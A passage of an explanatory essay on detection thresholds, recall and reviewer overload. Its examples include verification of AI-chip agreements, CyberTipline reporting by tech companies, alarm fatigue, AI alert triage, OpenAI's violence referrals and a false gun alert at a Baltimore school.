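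Baker and colleagues describe four routes for a violator. It can lie about what its declared chips did, declare a forbidden activity openly and hope that nobody notices, run undeclared work in a known data centre, or use a data centre that inspectors do not know about. They reason that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the detection probability of the whole system is approximately the probability for that route. They note an exception for violators who combine small violations on several routes.

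They propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four routes.

| Layer | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chip records that do not match the declared work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that the declared work would not produce |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns of declared work | Power use that the declared work cannot explain, or results that inspectors cannot reproduce |
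| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff reveal unintentionally, for instance through inconsistent answers |
| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, intercepted communications and computer networks |

Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent" and argue that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. They base this argument on how the layers work. They cannot yet measure joint miss rates because much of the technology still has to be built.

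The argument is strongest when technical layers are compared with human ones. A flaw in a chip's design does not stop an employee from talking, and a state that wanted to sabotage the chips would need engineers, who might inform on it. Inspectors can also get external sensors from suppliers they trust, even if they do not trust the chips' suppliers.

It is harder to argue that channels within the same group are independent. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of human intelligence depend on someone revealing the secret or lying unconvincingly, so a state can weaken them all at once by confining the secret to a few loyal people. Automation could also weaken them by reducing the number of people who know the secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but warn that developers may need far fewer people as AI takes over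 engineering work.

The technical layers also depend on one another. One proposed defence against secret data centres is a chip that blocks unauthorised work, but inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and older data centres by other means. Taps that capture only part of the network traffic would mainly supplement the reruns of declared work rather than provide an independent guarantee.

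Suppose each of six layers would catch half of the violations on a particular route. If the layers were independent, together they would catch 98.4%. If the three human layers always missed the same violations, the six would catch only as many as four independent layers, or 93.8%, and four times as many violations would get through.

### Finding hidden data centres

The secret data centre is probably the weakest of the four routes. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if an agreement has to cover smaller and smaller amounts of computing. Inspectors can shut down a known facility as a last resort, and only a handful of companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips. Finding hidden capacity gets much harder as facilities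 shrink.

They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimate the following for a facility that nobody has tried to hide:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually find it, because its cooling plant is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Its cooling units resemble those of hospitals and hotels |
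| 100 | 0.1 MW | It fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior |

The limit of 10,000 is based on a single public analysis. In it, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

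Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Public research traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The pair think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a limit, not an estimate of how many chips anyone has hidden, and it is loose, at about 100 times the size of a facility that satellites can usually find.

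*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that power records can reveal much smaller facilities. Developers can train an AI model across many small sites, or islands, that periodically exchange updates. The smallest island Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft agreement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With cooling, this island uses about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes.

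Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that power use would expose even a 100-chip facility, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts. Parshall adds evidence that few of them use power as steadily as an AI island. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only 6 had a load that constant. Utilities have also found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at sites that probably used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut theft by more than 80%.

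An island behind the meter of a much larger customer would not stand out, so Parshall turns to random inspections. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a 16-chip island. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would need 131 such islands to finish within two years, and inspectors can expose the whole run by finding one. If they visit a share v of the possible sites,

chance of missing every island = (1 − v)¹³¹

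The chance that the run goes undiscovered falls to 5% when v, the chance that any particular island is visited, is about 2.3%. This requires about 2,650 visits a year for two years. Low recall for each item can be enough when the evader needs many items and must keep all of them hidden.

| Operations in the training run | 16-chip islands needed | Visits a year for 95% detection | Visits a year in Parshall's worst case |
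|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The worst case allows for small islands inside much larger customers. For comparison, the US workplace-safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the programme looks feasible for the larger runs, but much less so under the strictest proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10²⁷. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only two islands, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year.

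These figures assume that an inspector who visits an island always recognises it. If inspectors recognised only a random half of the islands they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. If one disguise fooled every inspector, extra visits would not help.

Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters. This is reasonable when a government is looking for private evaders on its own territory, but a government that breaks an agreement could falsify its own power data. Other states would then have to rely more on satellite images, intelligence and records of chip sales. The weakest route therefore depends on who is hiding, since a channel that works well against a company may be nearly useless against a state.

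### How much recall is enough to deter evasion

A detection system can prevent violations without catching all of them. Let P be the chance that an evader gets caught. Parshall cites a standard result from the theory of inspections, which implies that evasion does not pay when

P × penalty > (1 − P) × gain

or, rearranged,

P > gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose a smuggler earns $10,000 from each shipment that gets through and loses $40,000 in goods and fines from each one that is caught. Smuggling loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. This break-even point follows the same form of rule as setting a detection threshold from the relative harms of false alarms and misses. A worst-case recall of 70% is already far above 20%, so raising it to 97% would not change this smuggler's decision. Recall well below 100% can therefore be enough when the aim is to discourage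 attempts.

The P in the formula is the evader's estimate of the chance of being detected and punished on the weakest route. A flag that a reviewer dismisses deters nobody, and neither does a channel that evaders have never heard of. But full publicity helps evaders find the gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system for outside experts to check and keeping other details secret, so that evaders have to worry about both.

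Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, because compliance then gives less protection. If an innocent party faces the same penalty with probability f, the left-hand side of the condition becomes (P − f) × penalty.

A state that expects a decisive advantage from a secret AI system may consider the gain far larger than any penalty. If the gain is 9 times the penalty, the chance of detection must exceed 90% to deter the state, and if it is 99 times the penalty, the chance must exceed 99%. Parshall's figures suggest that, for a run of 10²⁶ operations, raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% takes only about 1.8 times as many visits in the worst case, but deters evaders whose expected gain is 11 times as large.

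Some evaders will still try, perhaps because they underestimate the chance of detection or expect success to make them too powerful to punish. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify the response to a detected violation. Without a credible response, the penalty in the formula is zero. The formula also includes only the evader's gain, which may be much smaller than everyone else's loss. If a single success could be catastrophic, the level of recall that deters a rational evader is a minimum, and the operator should still ask how much it would cost to catch each additional violation.

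### Intrusion, untested methods and late detection

Covering every route means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. In Parshall's main case of 131 islands, inspectors would find about three islands in 5,300 visits. Collecting power data is also contentious. Parshall describes how Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has sued over the practice. He notes that American law protects commercial customers less than households, and that an island is very unlikely to be in a home because it needs so much power and cooling. These points reduce the intrusion but do not eliminate it, so an operator should count it among the harms of a false alarm.

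Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest using technology that reveals little beyond whether a test was passed, and requiring several parties to approve any use of the system to shut down chips. Their proposal covers only work that uses thousands of chips. This protects small users, but it leaves out many of the small facilities that may become the weakest point in detection as AI training gets more efficient. Tracking new chips from the few factories that make them is a sensible channel to add first because it would intrude on far fewer people than inspecting businesses at random, though it cannot find chips that left the factory before tracking began.

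The lack of testing is a more serious objection to counting on six layers. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Methods like Parshall's have been used to search for stolen electricity, but not yet for hidden AI chips.

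The best way to test the channels is to give skilled people full knowledge of them and ask them to get planted items through. More data on past violations would not be enough, because evaders change their methods and the most skilful ones may never appear in the records. The IAEA assesses its own equipment for vulnerabilities, often with help from outside laboratories, and Baker and colleagues recommend similar trials for AI verification. The freight service could send test shipments by every route it can think of and use the lowest detection rate as its estimate of worst-case recall.

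Detection can also come too late to be useful. IAEA training slides give goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based roughly on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for unirradiated material that could be used directly in a weapon, three months if it is irradiated, and a year for material that needs more processing.

Parshall's 95% is the chance of finding an island by the end of a two-year run. If inspectors visit at a steady rate, the chance is about 78% by the halfway point. A government that needs six months to respond would have an 89% chance of finding out in time. The two-year period assumes that an agreement has slowed progress in AI. Parshall estimates that at today's pace the longest run worth starting lasts about four and a half months, since a later run with better methods would overtake a longer one. A faster run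 needs more islands, so the number of visits a year hardly changes, but governments would have much less time to act on a discovery.

Some channels would reveal a violation only through its effects, such as a sudden military or scientific advance. Baker and colleagues point out that these signs may not appear until the harm has happened. An operator calculating worst-case recall should count only detections made while someone can still stop the violation.

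## Matching the number of flags to the people who review them

A flag on an illicit shipment achieves nothing until somebody reviews it and recognises what the shipment contains. End-to-end recall measures how often all of this happens:

end-to-end recall = share of relevant items flagged × share of those that someone reviews × share of the reviewed ones that the reviewer recognises

The first share is the detector's own recall. The calculations so far have in effect assumed that the other two shares are 100%.

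Suppose the freight service's reviewers recognise every illicit shipment they check, but have time for only 10,000 flags a year and take them in random order. They can check every flag at the strict setting, but only about half at the loose one.

| Setting | Flags | Illicit shipments flagged | Illicit shipments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, strict | 5,070 | 70 | 70 |
| One channel, loose | 20,090 | 90 | 45 |
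| Any of two channels, strict | 10,070 | 91 | 90 |
| Any of three channels, strict | 15,020 | 97 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold raises the detector's recall from 70% to 90% but lowers end-to-end recall from 70% to 45%, because reviewers don't have time to check every flag. Adding data channels can cause the same problem. Reviewers have almost exactly enough time to check the flags from two channels, but with three they find fewer illicit shipments than with one.

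Precision is a poor guide to setting the threshold when reviewers can check every flag. But when there are more flags than they can check and they review them in random order, the number of illicit shipments they find is the number of reviews multiplied by precision. Reviewers would have to check about 15,600 flags a year before the loose setting found as many illicit shipments as the strict one.

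### A million reports that nobody could use

The main American system for reporting online child sexual exploitation has had this problem on a large scale. US law requires online companies to report suspected cases to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police, including the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley released NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies that sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, 81% of the total, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

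Amazon's AI business sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, people at Amazon later reviewed the reports, found that 99.6% were false positives, and confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material. That is a precision of about 0.4%, close to the freight service's loose setting. Precision that low can be acceptable in a first filter, but Amazon sent the reports before anyone had reviewed them, so NCMEC and the police had to sort them.

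The 4,376 genuine reports were no more useful than the false ones because none of the 1.1 million reports identified a suspect or a location. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

Amazon's reports therefore had two separate faults, and other companies had one or the other.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | What NCMEC found | Fault |
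|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | False flags |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Almost all false, and none with a suspect or location | Both |
| X.AI | 135,000 | More than 90% at first had too little user information | Missing information |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% had any location information | Missing information |

Even end-to-end recall does not measure the loss when a true flag lacks usable information, because a reviewer can recognise the abuse and still have nobody to investigate. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, but adding information can. X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, made its old flags usable without changing its detector by resubmitting all its past reports with fuller user details. Extra detail makes false flags worse, because a precise location attached to a harmless picture can send police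 on a wasted visit.

A single figure for "actionable" reports does not show whether the rest were false alarms or real cases with too little evidence. Of the Snapchat reports on which police gave feedback, they judged more than 80% unusable. Some of these were presumably real cases, so the figure does not show that Snapchat's precision was below 20%.

### Meta's tips and Meta's reply

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of everything the CyberTipline received. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes testimony about Meta's reports from Fallon McNulty, who heads NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, at the trial of New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against the company. McNulty said that Meta had repeatedly reported the same viral images and memes, and that reports about hacked accounts had led police to the original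 owners, who were no help to investigators. About two-thirds of the task forces had at one time refused Meta's tips because their quality had fallen so far. New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026).

Refusing a whole source is worse than falling behind on it. Reviewers who check a random half of a queue still find about half of its genuine cases, but a task force that refuses a company's tips finds none of the genuine cases in those tips.

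Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the excess. He described a real incentive, because a company that fails to report abuse material breaks the law, while most of the burden of a needless report falls on the police. In terms of the cost rule, the company chooses its threshold as if false alarms did almost no harm. But McNulty also testified that the law lets companies choose much of what goes into a report, so the duty to report does not explain why so many reports were hard to use.

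Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account in a 19 May letter to Grassley. It said reports of adults trying to entice children had surged from 2024, partly because of a new federal law. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC therefore introduced a lower-priority category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to pass these on for information only, but in January 2026 Meta discovered that an error in NCMEC's code was still sending them straight to the task forces. Meta says fixing the error cut reports to the task forces by about 45%, excluding reports about abuse images.

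If so, the same investigators could review up to 1.8 times as large a share of the remaining reports of that kind, even though neither side had changed its detectors. Meta's own figure measures reports removed from the queue, not offenders found. A conversation in the lower category could still involve a dangerous adult.

The letter also describes true flags that may have failed because they lacked an explanation. Meta uses a classifier to spot children who claim to be adults. Its reports did not explain why Meta thought a self-described adult was a child, so police could not persuade judges to authorise requests for records. Meta now includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports and marks the cases in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a child. The extra context should also help police recognise the classifier's false positives, which NCMEC had complained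 about.

Cutting the number of reports is also risky. NCMEC said Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to concentrate on the most urgent cases.

By August 2026, NCMEC was reporting that all eight companies had "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon had retracted its false positives, and its staff now review detections from the public web before reporting them. TikTok had cut irrelevant reports, and Grindr had begun resubmitting old ones with location data. Meta had fixed a fault that produced about 3,900 duplicates in 2025, a trivial number compared with 11 million. The changes at Amazon and Grindr matter more because they address the fault that made each company's reports useless.

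### What false alarms and rare targets do to reviewers

The overload calculation assumes that reviewers work to a fixed standard until they run out of time. Real reviewers may stop taking flags seriously well before then, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Axelsson, whose base-rate arithmetic showed how few intrusion alarms are likely to be genuine, expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate every one. He took research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships to suggest that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Security specialists had long known that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when staff are more used to false alarms.

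Axelsson had no computer security experiments to draw on, and 50% cannot be a general limit. The ocean-wave experts kept checking images when only 19% of the flags were right, and the nuclear-test analysts reject more than half of the events their software proposes. Both groups' job is to work through a list, while Axelsson's officer probably had other duties that each alarm interrupted. A freight service can therefore expect more patience from full-time reviewers than from dock staff who have to stop unloading whenever an alarm sounds.

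People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they look at every item. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

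Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. They had moved along the ROC curve to a stricter threshold. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to find the largest effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

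A stricter threshold makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. But it is a mistake when a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. Lapses of attention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). The two explanations are compatible if people whose minds have drifted tend to answer "absent" without finishing the search.

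The precision of the flags is the share of items sent to reviewers that contain a target. It is 1.4% at the strict setting, close to the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment, and 0.45% at the loose one. If reviewers have time for every flag and miss 30% of the illicit shipments flagged at either setting, they find 49 at the strict setting and 63 at the loose one. The loose setting keeps its lead unless reviewers recognise less than 54% of its targets because they are rarer. Few experiments have tested targets rarer than 1 in 100, so nobody can say with confidence whether recognition would fall that far. If reviewers have time for only 10,000 flags, the number they find at the loose setting falls to 31.

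The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. It reports that only one helped people find more rare targets, which was to give them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they were right. This also raised false alarms, as a shift back to a looser threshold would. Feedback needs care, because Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger in studies that told people after every item whether they were right. People learn to expect no target when almost every message confirms that there was none.

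A service could make targets more common by planting test items among the flags. Raising targets to 10% of the strict queue would take about 490 planted shipments and almost 10% more reviewing. The evidence for planting items throughout a shift is weaker than the evidence for short bursts. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra targets did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image.

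### Ranking, merging and staging the reviews

Reviewing the highest scores first avoids much of the damage from a low threshold. With 10,000 reviews, the freight service's staff would find 81 illicit shipments, compared with 45 in random order, assuming they recognised every illicit shipment they reviewed. The effective threshold is then the score at which staff run out of time, whatever threshold was set. A service that ranks its queue should therefore report recall of 81% rather than the detector's 90%, because staff will never review the other nine illicit shipments it flagged.

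The ranking, like the threshold, should account for how much harm each shipment could do, so that a 1% chance of explosives comes before a 5% chance of untaxed cigarettes. This is harder when many companies send reports, because each one decides which of its CyberTipline reports to mark as urgent. Grindr left the location out of reports it had called high-priority.

Merging duplicate reports does less harm than ranking errors, provided the reports are true duplicates. Meta now puts copies of a viral image into one report, and Discord groups its reports into 12-hour batches. Batching may delay an urgent case, and a merged report must still list every account that shared the image, since one of them may belong to an abuser. A lower total doesn't prove that merging worked. Meta credits merging with much of the fall in reports in 2024, but McNulty saw a "severe decline" in both the quality and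 quantity of reports that year.

A quick check before the full review can work better than ranking if it brings in new information. Suppose a clerk phones the consignee about each of the 20,090 flags at the loose setting, and each call takes a tenth as long as a full review. If the calls clear 80% of the lawful shipments and wrongly clear 5% of the illicit ones, about 4,090 flags remain, including 85 or 86 illicit shipments. The calls and remaining reviews together take as long as about 6,100 full reviews, which is well within the limit. About 2% of the cases that reach full review are illicit, up from 0.45% without the calls.

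The gain comes from what the clerk learns on the phone. If the service cut the lawful flags to the same 4,000 by raising the detector's threshold, only 66 illicit shipments would remain flagged. But a long chain of quick checks can lose many relevant items. Four stages that each keep 95% of them would together lose 19%.

### AI triage can lose what the old system caught

Many organisations would like AI to do a quick first check. Computer security teams receive large numbers of automatic alerts, and a second model can decide which ones an analyst should see. That model needs updating as attacks change. In *STRAL*, Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) tested how an update affects individual detections. They first posted the study in May 2026 and revised it substantially in October.

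STRAL monitors the scores its model gives to incoming alerts. When the scores shift, it obtains the correct labels for a small selection of alerts, half close to the threshold and half with the highest scores, and trains the model further on them. Ndichu and Ozawa compared it with a frozen copy of the same model on past alerts in their original order. The hardest of their four tests had 16,077 important alerts among about 845,000.

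| | Frozen model | STRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts caught | 5,805 | 6,477 |
| Recall | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| False positives | 1,400 | 3,517 |

STRAL caught 3,000 alerts that the frozen model had missed, but it missed 2,328 (40%) of the alerts that the frozen model had caught. Overall, recall rose by four points and false alarms increased. Recall fell from 52% to 47% on alert types from the model's original training and rose from 18% to 32% on new types. Each update used only the latest labels and none of the original examples, so the model may have lost some of what it had learned, although the experiment does not establish this.

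The item-by-item figures suggest keeping both models, although an operator who looked only at recall would replace the old one. Flagging an alert if either model flags it would have caught 8,805 important alerts, for a recall of 55%, with 4,322 false positives. That is 2,328 more important alerts and 805 more false positives than with STRAL alone.

Ndichu and Ozawa tried a different safeguard, which accepts an update only if the updated model does no worse on past labelled examples. In this test it rejected all 71 proposed updates, so the model never changed, but the process used 3,550 labels, compared with STRAL's 2,000. In another test the safeguard cut false positives from 522 to 471 but still lost two detections, because doing well on past examples does not guarantee doing well on new ones.

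STRAL again produced both gains and losses on the full dataset of 8.5 million alerts and on all five smaller samples. On two much easier tests, it removed a few false positives and lost nothing. The experiments supplied correct labels immediately, which real analysts could not do, and did not measure analysts' time. An alert counted as "important" if the dataset's makers had labelled it so, and some of these alerts may not have been attacks.

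### When most of the flags are right

Reviewers can be overloaded even without many false alarms. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of these findings in November and concluded that few had led to fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 37,966 findings, of which maintainers had fixed 217. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

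Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are real. VulnCheck doubts this because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and because the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly right and partly based on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products. Even if Anthropic's precision were half what it claims, it would be far higher than any precision in the freight example, and the backlog would still be enormous.

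Too few people are available to repair the code. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked it to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average. Some of the reports were recent, and not every fix gets a public notice, so these figures understated the progress. Large companies with paid engineers coped better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

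Better ranking would get the worst flaws fixed first, but it cannot shorten the queue when reports arrive faster than people can handle them. Anthropic could send fewer reports or help write the repairs. Holding reports back is also risky, because Anthropic expects many other companies to develop equally capable models soon, and an attacker with one could find the same flaws before they are reported.

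## Deciding what a flag is allowed to trigger

A flag that leads only to a review does little or no harm to an innocent person. Some systems respond to a flag by stopping cargo, closing accounts or sending police, and a false alarm then does far more harm. A system that can trigger several of these actions needs a separate threshold for each.

### Why the threshold should rise with the harm of the action

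The cost rule for flags applies separately to each further step. A step is worth taking when the chance of guilt exceeds F / (F + B), where F is the harm the step does to an innocent party and B is the harm it prevents if the party is guilty. That chance depends on all the evidence so far, including the results of earlier steps, so it can be very different from the probability estimated from the detector's score. If each step against an illicit shipment prevents harm equal to the cost of 750 reviews, a step is worth taking when the chance of guilt exceeds F / (F + 750), with F measured in units of the cost of one review.

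| Step | Harm if the shipment is lawful, in reviews | Take the step if the chance of being illicit exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Review the scan and records | 1 | 0.13% |
| Open the container | 30 | 3.8% |
| Seize the cargo | 1,500 | 67% |
| Arrest the importer | 15,000 | 95% |

A flag from one channel at the strict setting means a 1.4% chance that the shipment is illicit, which justifies a review but not opening the container. Flags from two independent channels raise the chance to 66%, which is enough to open the container but slightly too low to seize the cargo. If the two channels share a tenth of their false alarms, the chance is only about 9%. That still justifies opening the container, but about ten in eleven seizures based on two flags would be wrong. Overestimating the channels' independence therefore does the most harm when flags trigger the most severe actions.

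No single threshold would work for every step. If officers arrested the importer of every shipment that deserved a review, they would arrest the importers of 10,700 lawful shipments a year to catch 82 illicit ones. If the service reviewed only shipments that justified an arrest, one channel would never flag anything, because even its highest-scoring shipments have only about a 36% probability of being illicit.

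B should include only the harm that earlier steps would not prevent. Once officers have seized the goods, arresting the importer prevents only future shipments. If the harm from those shipments would be less than the cost of 750 reviews, the threshold for an arrest is above 95%.

Officers can almost settle whether a freight flag is correct by opening the container, so they seldom have to seize cargo on a guess. But no search shows for certain what someone intends to do, so people who investigate possible violence often have to decide whether to call the police while still very unsure.

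Criminal law has long required stronger evidence for more serious actions. American police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause for an arrest, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%.

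### Tumbler Ridge and the step that OpenAI did not take

OpenAI screens ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be planning violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a process with several thresholds. Automated tools flag an account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police only when the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

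In February 2026, someone whom OpenAI had banned carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained how the company had handled the shooter's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, people had reviewed it, and OpenAI had banned the user in June 2025. The company did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

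The miss therefore came at the last step. The detector had already flagged this account, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, which may help in other cases.

A ban stops someone from using that account to plan an attack, but it does nothing to change their intentions, and it closes the channel that revealed them. OpenAI tries to spot banned people who open new accounts, but it did not find this user's second account until the perpetrator's name became public.

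By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria allow for users who pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

It is easy to loosen criteria to cover one known case, but much harder to know how many harmless people they then cover too. Suppose 1,000 banned users look as worrying as this one did, one of them will attack, and a referral gives police an even chance of preventing it. Referring all 1,000 is worthwhile if an attack does more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a needless referral. A mass shooting probably does that much more harm than a quiet visit from an officer, but perhaps not that much more than an armed raid or weeks in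 custody. The right threshold for OpenAI therefore depends on what police do with its referrals, which the company does not control.

### What 200 referrals reveal

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the post does not give the number of arrests, the countries involved, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of users the referrals came from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the post offers no way to check the figure independently.

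To calculate precision and recall from this number, we would need to know how many of the 200 people were planning violence and how many other ChatGPT users were too. If 20 of the 200 were planning violence, out of 25 such users in total, precision was 10% and recall was 80%. If 180 were, out of 2,000 in total, precision was 90% and recall was 9%. Arrest figures would help estimate precision but would not settle it, because a police visit can prevent the attack that would have proved the referral right.

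A rise in referrals would be just as ambiguous. It could come from looser criteria, better detection, more users or more violence.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports in support. One, as Rijo recounts, concerns a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral almost certainly came before the quarter that the figure of 200 covers.

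The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the people deciding whether to lock the farmer up had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who were deciding only whether to refer him. More harmful steps should require more evidence.

OpenAI is also adding milder steps, which can have lower thresholds. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Parents with linked accounts already receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a chat by mistake annoys a novelist or a history student for a few minutes, so OpenAI can do it on weak evidence and without a human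 reviewer. These steps also let the company respond to users who worry its reviewers but don't meet the threshold for calling the police.

### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Review makes false alarms cheap only if cancelling a flag also stops the action. In Baltimore County, Maryland, it did not.

The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. According to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, trained safety staff are supposed to review each alert immediately, and the school system notifies the police only if the staff validate it.

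On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04, and three reviewers, one of whom worked with the county police department, had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

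The student, Taki Allen, had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. According to Griffin (2025), he alleged that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him. He said they found only the crisp packet he had put in his pocket. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* also reports that officers arrived with guns drawn and temporarily detained him. The police defended their actions.

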